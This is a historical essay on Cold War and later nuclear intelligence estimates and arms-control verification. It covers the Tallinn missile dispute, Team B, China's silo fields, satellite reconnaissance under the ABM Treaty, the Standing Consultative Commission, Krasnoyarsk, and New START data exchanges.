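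Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who broadly sided with Wohlstetter, recalled forecasts, also far too high, that the Soviet Union would deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors against ballistic missiles and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100. The forecasts were of numbers too, but they depended on a judgement about what kind of weapon the Soviet Union was building.

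Paul C. Warnke, another former defence official, replied the following year. As his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), he argued, without disputing the figures, that a lead in nuclear weapons was not worth pursuing. His argument was about what the United States should have built, so it would hold whether the forecasts were high or low.

### The Tallinn line

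In July 1964 Corona film showed two launch sites of an unfamiliar design, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and the other near Cherepovets, north of Moscow. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, interpreters could see preparations at Tallinn for five batteries of six launch positions each, some buildings about 900 metres away and a security fence. No missiles or electronics had arrived. The site could have been meant to shoot down either aircraft or ballistic missiles, and that December the agencies called any judgement premature.

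The question mattered because the Soviet Union went on to build more than 100 such sites, with 18 to 30 launchers at each. It was also building a system around Moscow that was certainly for missile defence, but it planned only 128 interceptors there and installed 64. The United States could overwhelm the Moscow system by sending more warheads than there were interceptors. A national network of about 2,000 launchers would be much harder to exhaust, even if each one worked poorly. MIRVs offered an affordable way to add enough warheads. In November 1964 the United States decided to deploy them, a few weeks before the agencies said they could not yet tell what the Tallinn sites were for.

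By late 1965 the CIA thought the system had little or no ability to stop missiles, while the intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought missile defence was its main purpose. In February 1966 CIA analysts found a photograph of what seemed to be the system's missile at a test range. The missile appeared to have a cluster of boosters and no wings, which suggested a fast weapon for use above the atmosphere. The following year they realised that a shadow had misled them and that this was the same winged missile they knew from other pictures. Wings are useful only in air, so the main targets had to be aircraft. The analysts also noted that the radars resembled older anti-aircraft sets and that no site had facilities for nuclear warheads, which most of them thought a missile-defence weapon would need.

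In 1967 the Air Force still maintained that the Soviet Tallinn system could intercept missiles more than 70 miles away. It argued partly that the United States had recorded many unidentified Soviet radar signals, some of which might be guiding the Tallinn missile. The DIA's director thought missile defence unlikely but could not rule it out, and he regarded the remaining doubt as a danger in itself. More photographs of launch positions could not have removed that doubt.

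A CIA officer pointed out in an internal memo that the dispute served the Air Force's budget interests, because the Air Force would operate the new Minuteman III missile with its MIRVs. But the officer also wrote that the service had a genuine reason for concern, since it had to get warheads through Soviet defences.

*'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, by the CIA analyst Stevens, criticises a similar chain of reasoning about a different Soviet radar. A colleague had designed an imaginary missile-defence system that fitted the radar's appearance and signals, tested it mathematically, and then assumed that Soviet engineers were pursuing it. A design that fits the evidence may be only one of many that do, and Stevens thought that technical intelligence should stop at setting out the possibilities.

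The objections weakened each year, and by 1971 no agency dissented from the CIA's view. The missile, later known as the SA-5, could not intercept ballistic missiles. Western governments eventually learned a good deal about it, because the Soviet Union exported it widely and some came under NATO control when Germany reunified. The United States had completed its response long before then. It first tested its MIRV missiles in August 1968 and had Minuteman III in service by 1970. That programme cost about $12 billion, when the entire annual defence budget had recently been $51 billion.

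MIRVs already appealed to some officials as a cheaper way to deliver warheads, so Tallinn was not the only reason for them. But the Moscow system alone was a weak justification, and even a hawkish Senate subcommittee thought in 1968 that the United States could defeat it without MIRVs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Congress in 1967 that American planning had to assume some form of missile defence around major Soviet cities by the early 1970s.

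Nitze defended the high forecasts by arguing that the Soviet Union had tested an earlier system against both aircraft and missiles, then dropped the missile-defence role because MIRVs would defeat it. On his account, the American response helped make the forecast wrong. This may be true of the earlier system, but it explains Tallinn poorly, because the CIA had recognised the Tallinn missile as an anti-aircraft weapon a year before the first MIRV test.

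### Team B

Garthoff argues that the low forecasts of the 1960s contributed to the next alarm. As the Soviet force outgrew those forecasts, critics concluded that the agencies had been complacent about Soviet aims as well as numbers. In 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed to let a panel of outsiders study the same secret evidence as the official estimators and write a competing report. The panel, known as Team B, conceded that its twelve weeks of work had been too short and that its report had flaws, but stood by its criticisms.

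Most of the disputes Garthoff describes were about what Soviet weapons could do, and about what the Soviet Union would build and why. He checks the panel's claims against what the United States later learned.

| Team B's position in 1976 | Later knowledge |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235, and their range was shorter than Team B thought |
| The SS-18 and SS-19 missiles were highly accurate | Team B had overestimated their accuracy |
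| The Soviet Union would field a mobile missile-defence system | It did not |
| The official estimate was wrong to expect only a small force of SS-16 mobile ICBMs | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| The needs of the civilian economy did not hold back the arms build-up | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |
| Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority within ten years to challenge the West directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

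Team B also looked for evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. It found none and considered this ominous. When satellites had photographed half of the likely missile areas and analysts had found no launcher, they could estimate how many they might have missed. They could not make a similar estimate for a secret laboratory programme, so the lack of evidence was no reason for reassurance or alarm.

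Garthoff dislikes the whole Team B exercise and judges almost all of the panel's criticisms wrong, but readers can accept the comparison for bombers and missiles without sharing his opinion. The panel's claims about Soviet aims are harder to check. Gorbachev's policy in 1986 does not prove what Leonid Brezhnev hoped for in 1976, although it shows that Team B was wrong about where Soviet policy was heading. Garthoff also finds that the panel had little direct effect on later official estimates, which themselves generally overstated the threat.

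The alarm over missile accuracy lasted into the 1980s as the "window of vulnerability", a supposed period when Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Pavel Podvig argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that this window never existed. Some American projections had given the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, or almost nine for each of the 1,601 launchers it had in 1975. By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet Union had about 10,700 long-range warheads and bombs of all kinds in 1990.

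### The Semipalatinsk site

Team B complained that the official estimate paid too little attention to Soviet work on particle beams, streams of charged particles that might destroy incoming warheads. Much of the concern was about a guarded compound at the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Satellite photographs showed a building with very thick walls and large steel spheres. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, believed that nuclear explosions inside such spheres would power a beam weapon, and he took his warnings to the public after he retired. The CIA more cautiously called the compound Unidentified Research and Development Facility-3.

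After the Cold War it became clear that the compound had tested reactors for nuclear rocket engines. Heavy shielding and strong pressure vessels suit that work as well as a weapon, so the visible features had never favoured Keegan's explanation. The Tallinn dispute had moved closer to an answer because the Soviet Union deployed the missile outdoors in large numbers. The compound was a single research site where the important work took place indoors, so photographs of it provided no comparable evidence.

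### China's silo fields

Commercial satellites have since allowed people outside government to do similar work. In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, identified about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in western China. In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described a second field near Hami. A third, in Inner Mongolia, became public in August. Until then China had operated only about 20 ICBM silos.

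The builders had covered their excavations with inflatable domes, which stood about three kilometres apart in a grid and resembled those at a known Chinese missile training area. At Hami, Korda and Kristensen could see 14 domes and cleared ground for another 19. They estimated from the site's outline that the total would eventually reach about 110. Later counts put the three fields at roughly 320 silos.

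The silo count did not establish the size of the threat, because a photograph of a closed silo does not show whether it holds a missile or how many warheads that missile carries. The fields would hold 320 warheads with one in every silo, and 960 with three in each. Lewis suggested that China might instead move a small number of missiles among many silos, so that an attacker would have to target every silo.

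The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese forces, published in December 2025, estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. It put the country's total stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and said that growth had slowed, but still projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated at least 600 warheads for January 2025. The agreement between the two stockpile estimates is only limited confirmation, because independent researchers rely partly on American government statements for warheads they cannot see.

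So far the main surprise has been how fast China's nuclear arsenal has grown. In 2020 the Pentagon thought China had a little over 200 warheads and would at least double that number within a decade. By the Pentagon's later estimates, China passed 400 in about two years. As with Soviet launchers in the 1960s, observers could count what China had started to build but misjudged how much more it would start. Nobody now seriously disputes the approximate number of silos, but analysts still disagree about how many warheads they will hold and what Chinese leaders want them for. Estimates on those questions could still turn out to be inflated or too low.

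## How satellite reconnaissance came to be accepted and protected by treaty

American satellites could count Soviet silos only because the Soviet Union neither attacked the satellites nor hid the silos. In the early 1960s it insisted that spying from space was illegal, but in 1972 it signed a treaty promising not to interfere with the satellites.

### From protest to silence

Sputnik had set a precedent for orbiting over other countries but not for photographing them, and Soviet lawyers distinguished between the two. According to Perry's *The Faces of Verification* (1977), one of them wrote in a Moscow journal in 1960 that collecting intelligence by satellite was unlawful. Americans compared space to the high seas, which any ship may cross, while Soviet writers treated the space above their country as its airspace. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study by the physicist Allan Krass,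 points out a difficulty with the Soviet view, which is that the region "above" a country is always changing because the atmosphere turns with the earth but the space beyond it does not.

In June 1962 the Soviet Union took its objection to the United Nations, where it proposed a declaration of principles for space with a clause calling satellite intelligence-gathering incompatible with mankind's aims there. The United States rejected the clause. The Soviet delegates dropped it in the autumn of 1963, and that December the General Assembly adopted a declaration without it. Khrushchev had already shifted his position in private in July 1963, when he suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites could replace on-site inspectors in checking a nuclear test ban.

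The Soviet government never officially explained the change. Krass thinks the most likely reason is that Soviet leaders saw how much they would gain from their own satellites, which could watch American bases, NATO exercises and wars elsewhere. Muszyński-Sulima also links the end of the protests to Zenit, the first Soviet photographic satellite, and dates its first launch to 1963. But a Zenit with the cover name Kosmos 4 had brought back film in April 1962, two months before the Soviet proposal at the UN. One successful flight evidently did not change Soviet policy. The Soviet Union had more to hide than the United States did, and it may have preferred a ban until its own satellites were flying regularly.

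The Soviet Union also had no practical way to stop American satellites. In 1963 it had no proven weapon against them, and hiding every large military site would have been very expensive. Krass compares photography with the interception of telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight. A government can make telemetry unreadable by encoding it, as the Soviet Union did from the mid-1970s. This is good evidence that the Soviet Union tolerated photography partly because it could not prevent it. But it successfully tested a satellite weapon from 1968 onwards and still left American satellites alone.

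American secrecy probably helped too. In 1961 the Kennedy administration stopped officials from discussing reconnaissance satellites in public, and Krass considers this a major reason for the informal agreement's success. From 1962 both countries listed their launches in a UN register without having to state their military purpose. Soviet leaders therefore never had to publicly defend tolerating American spying. They may not have found the subject very embarrassing, though. In May 1964 Khrushchev told former US senator William Benton that Soviet satellites were photographing American bases, and offered to show him the pictures. The Soviet Union was probably silent in 1963 mainly because it could not stop the satellites. The value of its own Zenit satellites better explains why the silence lasted once it had an anti-satellite weapon.

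### Planning to monitor a treaty

For most of the 1960s American officials still demanded that any agreement to limit weapons allow inspectors to check them on site. Soviet officials usually replied that inspection was an excuse for espionage. Perry traces how the Americans gave way. Some arms-control officials argued in 1965 that the United States could check limits on missile launchers without inspectors. Paul Warnke, then at the Pentagon, publicly suggested the same in October 1967. The government privately accepted the idea after July 1968 and made it official policy in 1970, when the Soviet Union ruled inspection out.

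This left satellites as the main way to monitor a treaty, and that role rescued HEXAGON, a satellite in development that would cover as much ground as Corona in about as much detail as Gambit. The Nixon administration cancelled it in the spring of 1969 to save money. According to The Space Review, Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, objected, and Roland Inlow wrote a series of papers defending it. Inlow, who ten years earlier had worked out how many builders a Soviet missile force would need, showed that the American proposals for the coming Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) all assumed HEXAGON would be available to search Soviet territory. CIA studies had also found that a rival project, an orbiting laboratory with a crew, would take blurred pictures. Nixon restored HEXAGON and cancelled the laboratory. The budget office tried to cut HEXAGON again that November, but by then the talks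 had begun and the intelligence agencies agreed that they needed it.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) also worked out what monitoring would cost. It already planned four HEXAGON and four Gambit missions a year. In the worst case, it would need six of each, at an extra cost of $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for Gambit. The additional HEXAGONs would search towns and other built-up areas for mobile missile defences, and the additional Gambits would watch naval weapons more closely, but the NRO never flew this many missions.

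| | HEXAGON launches | Gambit launches |
|---|---|---|
| Planned per year in 1969 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst case for monitoring a treaty | 6 | 6 |
| 1972 | 3 | 4 |
| 1973 | 3 | 3 |
| 1974 | 2 | 3 |
| 1975 | 2 | 2 |
| 1976 | 1 | 2 |

Later HEXAGONs stayed in orbit much longer, so the fall in launches does not mean that the United States was watching less. The Space Review infers that the satellites were improving so quickly that the NRO could monitor the treaty with fewer of them.

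The people who ran the satellites were less confident in them than the people negotiating the treaty. In January 1971 an NRO officer wrote that the office's representative needed to "temper the optimism" about its satellites. A month later the NRO asked for a formal role in the working group on verification, complaining that other agencies had been describing its capabilities for it. In August 1972 General Lew Allen said that photographs would probably not expose a Soviet missile-defence interceptor disguised as an anti-aircraft missile. He added that the Soviet Union could switch off the missile's telemetry, and the United States would have no grounds to protest because operational anti-aircraft missiles often flew without it.

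Confidence was useful in itself, however, because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Perry describes the American position as assuming that satellites would produce conclusive evidence of a violation, that no serious build-up could stay hidden for long, and that Soviet leaders believed both and so would not try. The last assumption depended on the others, and even modest uncertainty about American satellites or Soviet skill at deception could undermine the whole position.

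### Article XII

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted each country to two missile-defence sites, and the Interim Agreement, which limited missile launchers. Article XII of the treaty contains the promises about monitoring, and Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats them almost word for word. Neither document mentions satellites. Both use the phrase "national technical means", which, as Krass notes, first appeared in a treaty with the ABM Treaty. Perry dates the phrase to the 1963 test ban, but that treaty has no clause on verification. Helms told an audience at the National War College that Washington and Moscow would both know what the phrase meant.

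Each side was to use its own national technical means (NTM) to check the other's compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Neither government wanted to define NTM. Krass explains that the Americans did not want to list their secret systems, and that any system missing from a list might lose its protection. The Soviet Union did not want to recognise American listening stations in other countries.

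The reference to international law implied that satellites were legal, but it left room to argue that some uses were not. The American delegation had planned to state on the record that neither side would have to change its current practices. The Soviet delegation at first agreed to stay silent, then announced in February 1972 that it would reply that Article XII was sufficient. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree that existing practices were legal, while the State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency wanted no formal statement at all. An NRO officer worried that without one the Soviet Union might later challenge satellites or foreign ground stations. The two governments published no such statement with the treaty. In 1979 a Soviet article on space law claimed that satellite observation became unlawful if it gathered intelligence for any purpose other than checking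 a treaty. Satellite photography cannot be limited in this way, because a photograph that confirms the number of silos also shows their positions to anyone planning an attack.

Each side promised not to interfere with the other's NTM as long as they operated as the previous clause required. The promise covered attacks on satellites, but not building or testing weapons for such attacks. The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon in October 1970, during the talks. French newspapers then reported interference with an American satellite. The NRO had no evidence of this, but the reports made NATO governments worry that the agreement might not forbid such interference. The Soviet Union later suspended its tests and resumed them in 1976, and the United States began developing a new anti-satellite weapon of its own. President Jimmy Carter, who regarded reconnaissance satellites as essential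 to arms control, opened talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons, but they produced no agreement.

Krass thought either side would attack a satellite only if war already seemed close, because the attack would itself be an act of aggression. The protection was therefore weakest in a severe crisis, when each side would most need to see what the other was doing.

It could also be hard to tell whether interference had taken place. Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, passed on a Pentagon paper about one such case. In late 1975 an American early-warning satellite detected several bright events in the Soviet Union, which raised the possibility that the Soviets were using lasers against it. Analysts eventually concluded that the events were large fires along broken gas pipelines.

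Each side promised not to deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification, but neither had to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always covered its submarines could go on doing so. The promise applied only to what the treaty limited, so a government could hide a new tank or the accuracy of a missile without breaking the promise.

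### The Standing Consultative Commission

Under Article XIII, the two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which met in Geneva to consider doubts about compliance. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. A side that had doubts asked for an explanation, received a reply and could raise the matter again at a later session. The commission had no judge and could not impose a decision. Both sides kept its proceedings private. American intelligence analysts took possible violations to an interagency group, and the president decided which ones to raise.

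The Pentagon paper that Connor passed on describes the main disputes up to January 1976.

| Raised by | Concern | Reply | Position in January 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | New silos that might hold extra ICBMs | They were launch-control centres | The United States agreed, but wanted assurance that no one could convert them |
| United States | Growing use of covers and other concealment | There was no violation and no growing pattern | Closed in April 1975, after some of the practices had stopped |
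| United States | An anti-aircraft radar tracking long-range missiles in tests | It was taking measurements for the test range | Closed after the activity stopped |
| United States | The SS-19, a missile about 50 per cent larger than the one before it | The agreement limited launchers, not missiles | Moved to the talks on a new treaty |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over American Minuteman silos | They protected building work from the weather | Open |
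| Soviet Union | Old American launchers that might be reactivated | They had been out of use for years | Not pursued at the latest session |
| Soviet Union | A new American radar in Alaska | It was for verification, space tracking and early warning | Not pursued at the latest session |

The radar in the third row belonged to the SA-5, the missile from the Tallinn sites. The ABM Treaty forbade testing anti-aircraft radars "in an ABM mode". Such testing could help turn an air-defence network into a missile defence. American monitors first detected suspicious signals from the radar in 1973 and connected them to missile flights in April 1974. The American commissioner raised the matter in February 1975, and American monitors did not detect the activity after that month. Soviet officials denied any violation, and the Pentagon never learned what the radar had been doing. The commission later agreed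 on a definition, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* reprints. Under it, a radar did not break the rule merely because a missile passed through its field of view during normal operation.

Two American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, gave a favourable account of the commission in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Both thought privacy had made the exchanges more candid. Graybeal said the Americans had raised the radar question without revealing how they knew about it. They were judging an institution they had helped to run, but the outcome of the radar dispute supports them. In the SS-19 dispute, however, the commission could not hold the Soviet Union to the American definition of a "heavy" missile. The United States had announced that definition on its own during the earlier negotiations,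 and the Soviet Union had disagreed with it.

Secrecy made it hard to persuade anyone outside the government. From late 1974 the American press and members of Congress accused the Soviet Union of cheating, while officials said little about the evidence. The Pentagon paper concedes that this silence may have contributed to rumours and false allegations. The satellites' existence was hardly a secret. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told an audience that space photography was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme because it showed how many missiles the enemy had, and newspapers printed the remark. But the government did not openly acknowledge photographing the Soviet Union from space until Carter did so in October 1978.

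Carter was then trying to win support for a second SALT treaty, and Krass believes he might have released satellite photographs to help his case if the intelligence agencies had not resisted. Without the photographs, the public had to take the government's word that it could detect cheating. In 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, had proposed an openly acknowledged satellite built only for checking treaties. The government could have used it to support an accusation without exposing its secret satellites, but the administration did not accept the idea.

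Secrecy about satellite reconnaissance also caused problems within the US government. When a Soviet missile-defence radar near Moscow illuminated an American satellite, the State Department wanted to protest. The NRO objected because a protest would reveal that the satellite had recorded the radar's signals.

### Coded telemetry

Satellite photographs show the size of a missile but not how much it can carry. The second SALT treaty, signed in June 1979, limited how much missiles could carry, and the best evidence of this was telemetry, the signals a missile transmits during a test flight. But telemetry also helps analysts estimate a missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union wanted to protect that information, and by the time of the negotiations it was already encoding part of its telemetry.

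As a compromise, the two sides agreed that each could transmit telemetry however it liked, including in code, but could not deliberately deny information when doing so "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". They did not specify which signals a monitor needed. The CIA wanted a complete ban on encoding, but parts of the American armed forces wanted to keep the option of encoding American tests, and the United States never formally proposed a ban. Dmitri Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, said in 1979 that his country would not encode anything essential to verification. The American press later reported that the telemetry from some tests of a new missile was entirely in code.

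The United States took complaints to the SCC, where Soviet officials reasonably asked which data it needed and was not receiving. The Americans declined to answer because a precise reply would have revealed what their antennas could intercept and where their coverage was weak. This was a *transparency-security trade-off*, in which information that proves compliance can also help a rival to attack or compete. In this case, even specifying the missing data carried a risk. Any American claim that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty was also weaker because the Senate never approved it.

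Krass thought a complete ban on encoding telemetry was the most promising solution because nobody would have to decide which signals mattered. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 largely adopted this approach. It banned almost all encoding during missile tests and required each side to give the other recordings of its telemetry.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A nationwide missile defence needs large radars, which take years to build. The ABM Treaty restricted these radars so that each side would have early notice if the other began preparing such a defence. It required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because a radar in the interior would be better placed to guide interceptors and harder for an attacker to destroy.

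In the summer of 1983, an American satellite photographed an enormous radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Analysts could measure the radar's location and direction from photographs, so the treaty rule suited the evidence satellites could provide, but the photographs could not show its purpose directly. When the United States raised the matter in the SCC, Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. American officials doubted this because the building closely resembled a known early-warning radar at Pechora.

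In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in 1985 he dropped the qualification. Some American officials saw it as the beginning of a national missile defence. Others thought it filled a gap in Soviet warning of missiles launched from submarines in the North Pacific. The Soviet Union accused the United States of breaking the treaty by modernising its own early-warning radars in Greenland and England.

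Several years of private discussion failed to settle the dispute. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Reagan complained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that exchanges in the commission and his own meetings with Gorbachev had not led the Soviet Union to correct its violations. He was referring to all the violations his administration alleged.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US House of Representatives and their advisers walk through the unfinished station. The visitors reported ordinary construction with no protection against nuclear attack, which made it an unlikely command post for a missile defence. The Soviet Union suspended construction the following month. In October 1989, after his government had agreed to demolish the station, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it was an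 open violation of the treaty. According to later Russian accounts, the military needed a warning radar for that direction and built it inland because a site in the far north would have cost much more.

American satellites found the violation at Krasnoyarsk before the radar could operate, and it never did. But six years passed between the photograph and the Soviet admission. In the SA-5 case the Soviet Union could stop a few tests quietly, whereas at Krasnoyarsk it had to abandon a huge building and admit that its explanation had been false. It did so only under Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. The photographs did not prevent some American officials from exaggerating Soviet aims. These officials were right about the violation but probably wrong that the radar was the start of a national missile defence.

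### Whether the regime steadied the rivalry

In *The Long Peace* (1987), the historian John Lewis Gaddis counted the "reconnaissance satellite regime" among the reasons the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers. He argued that each government had learned to live with being watched, and that this made a surprise attack harder to prepare and arms control easier to check. Muszyński-Sulima notes that Gaddis wrote before the United States declassified Corona and relied on the history of Samos, a satellite programme that produced little intelligence. This mistake does not weaken his main argument, because the United States had received far more information from satellites than Gaddis could have known.

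Muszyński-Sulima gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Clouds hid Cuba from a Corona satellite sent to photograph it, but pictures of Eastern Europe showed only limited military preparations. Kennedy's advisers concluded that the Soviet Union was not preparing for a major war. The pictures probably helped them stay calm, although Kennedy also had other strong reasons for caution.

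The same photographs could make an attack more tempting. Krass describes satellites as among the most important sources for American nuclear target lists. In September 1961, the month the agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet missile force, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen circulated a study of a first strike on the Soviet Union. Such a strike seemed feasible because the Soviet force was small and the Americans were learning where it was, but Kennedy did not order one. Satellites became more reassuring later in the 1960s, when both sides had too many protected missiles for a first strike to destroy.

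The effect of satellites is also difficult to separate from that of nuclear deterrence, which would have discouraged war in any case. Most of the evidence comes from American records, because the relevant Russian archives remain largely closed. To show that Soviet leaders were adapting to surveillance, Muszyński-Sulima cites the mistaken American forecast of 1964, which assumed that they would hold back because the United States would detect a build-up and respond. The Soviet Union then went ahead with the build-up under satellite observation.

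## Treaty data exchanges and how they were checked

The SALT agreements of 1972 protected each side's satellites but did not require either government to keep the other informed about its forces. Negotiators added that duty over the next forty years, starting with a single table of totals in 1979 and ending with a running record of every long-range missile and bomber.

### From American numbers to declared ones

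In the early strategic arms talks, both delegations worked largely from American figures for Soviet forces. In a conference transcript at the National Security Archive, a former Soviet participant recalled that his side never volunteered a figure. It waited for the Americans to offer one and then agreed, or sometimes added or subtracted a little. He told the story for laughs, but an American record of the final bargaining over SALT I fits his account. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suggests to Soviet officials a starting figure of 740 submarine missiles, "or maybe even 768", and tells them that either way they will end up with 62 submarines and 950 missiles.

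Soviet diplomats often knew little about their own country's weapons. According to the National Security Archive transcript, one asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to let the negotiators visit a factory or an airfield, and learned that this was impossible because the aircraft were top secret. The transcript also records that he had seen the Backfire bomber only in an American magazine, and used its NATO name in his telegrams because he did not know the Russian one. Such a delegation's acceptance of an American figure confirmed very little, and the delegation had no reason to correct an estimate that was too low.

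In SALT II the Soviet Union put its own totals in writing. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces both the agreed data base, which gives figures for 1 November 1978, and the separate declarations each side made at the signing on 18 June 1979.

| | United States, November 1978 | Soviet Union, November 1978 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
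| ICBM launchers with MIRVs | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| Submarine missile launchers with MIRVs | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 156 |
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,504 |

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) set a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. By the treaty's own figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers to meet the lower ceiling, and the United States 34. The Soviet figures also show 48 more launchers with MIRVs after less than eight months, while the total number of launchers did not change.

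These were totals without locations, and neither side could send inspectors to check them. They also followed the treaty's definitions, which did not always match usable forces. According to a later compilation by the Federation of American Scientists, several hundred American B-52s counted under the treaties were not operational and sat in storage in Arizona. The Backfire did not appear in the Soviet column. Brezhnev instead assured Carter that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. The two governments had promised to update the table when the treaty entered into force, but the treaty never entered into force.

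### Sites, spares and tanks

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, many of which travelled on trucks. Satellites could photograph the bases but could not reliably count mobile missiles or spares in storage. The treaty therefore came with a memorandum that gave the coordinates of each missile base, depot, factory and repair plant and the number of missiles and launchers there. Inspectors visited the listed sites in 1988 to check these figures and later watched the missiles being destroyed. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991.

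This method worked only for places on the list. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type of missile the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had handed them over before signing and left them out of its data. The right to inspect also lapsed in 2001. George Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia cheated on the treaty by deploying a missile it banned, but the United States did not make that accusation publicly until well after inspections had ended. Inspectors might not have found the missile anyway, because they had no right to search undeclared sites.

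START I, signed in 1991, extended the listing of sites to long-range missiles and bombers, but it did not count actual warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each launcher was assigned a number of warheads, so counting launchers gave an upper limit. In January 1997, Russia's land-based missile force had 762 systems, which the treaty treated as carrying 3,700 warheads. The real number could differ, according to the Russian research site armscontrol.ru, because every heavy missile counted as having ten warheads although some had one. Anyone who read the treaty figure as a count of real warheads would have overestimated the Russian force.

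The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) applied the same approach to tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each member gave the others a yearly list of its holdings, by unit and location, and accepted inspections of the declared sites. The Vienna Document is a political agreement first adopted in 1990 by a wider group of European states, the United States and Canada. It added yearly information on units, manpower, major weapons and plans, and visits to check that information.

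The first Soviet declaration under the conventional-forces treaty caused an immediate dispute. Before the signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. It had also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed their equipment did not count. The other members rejected that claim, and in June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the equipment against its limits. The yearly exchange with Russia largely ended when Russia suspended the treaty in 2007.

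### How New START worked

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It entered into force on 5 February 2011. Both governments then had 45 days to report their numbers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* gives the first totals as 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States, and 1,537 on 521 for Russia. Russia was already below the limits on deployed warheads and on deployed missiles and bombers, seven years before the deadline.

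The verification cycle is easiest to follow through the life of one missile:

1. The missile receives a unique identifier, a number that stays with it from then on. Its owner adds it to the shared database of weapons and sites.
2. When the missile moves to a base or a depot, or changes status, its owner notifies the other side. These messages pass between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices in Washington and Moscow. Bombers follow a similar rule, and the Arms Control Association mentions that one spending more than 24 hours outside its home country triggered a notification.
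3. Every six months, both governments send updated figures for their whole force. The missile should appear in the total for the base named in the latest notification.
4. Inspectors visit the base at short notice. They can read the missile's identifier and may choose to have its warheads counted.
5. Throughout this time, each side's satellites photograph the other's bases on a schedule of their own. The treaty repeated the older promises not to interfere with them or hide weapons from them.

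Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones, such as depots. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front section. Covers hid the warheads' design but still let the inspectors count them.

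To help with new or altered weapons, the sides also exchanged telemetry from some test launches and put certain weapons on display. The State Department (2012) reported that Russia had by then shown its RS-24 mobile missile and launcher, and that the United States had shown two types of bomber and a submarine converted to carry cruise missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts the chance to see the RS-24, a new missile with several warheads, among the main gains of the treaty's first year. A Bilateral Consultative Commission, the successor to the SCC, met at least twice a year to deal with questions.

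The State Department's running totals show how heavily both countries used the system.

| Date | Notifications since February 2011 | Inspections since February 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | more than 1,000 | 8 |
| February 2018 | more than 14,700 | 252 |
| 2020 | 19,852 | 328 |
| 1 February 2023 | 25,449 | 328 |

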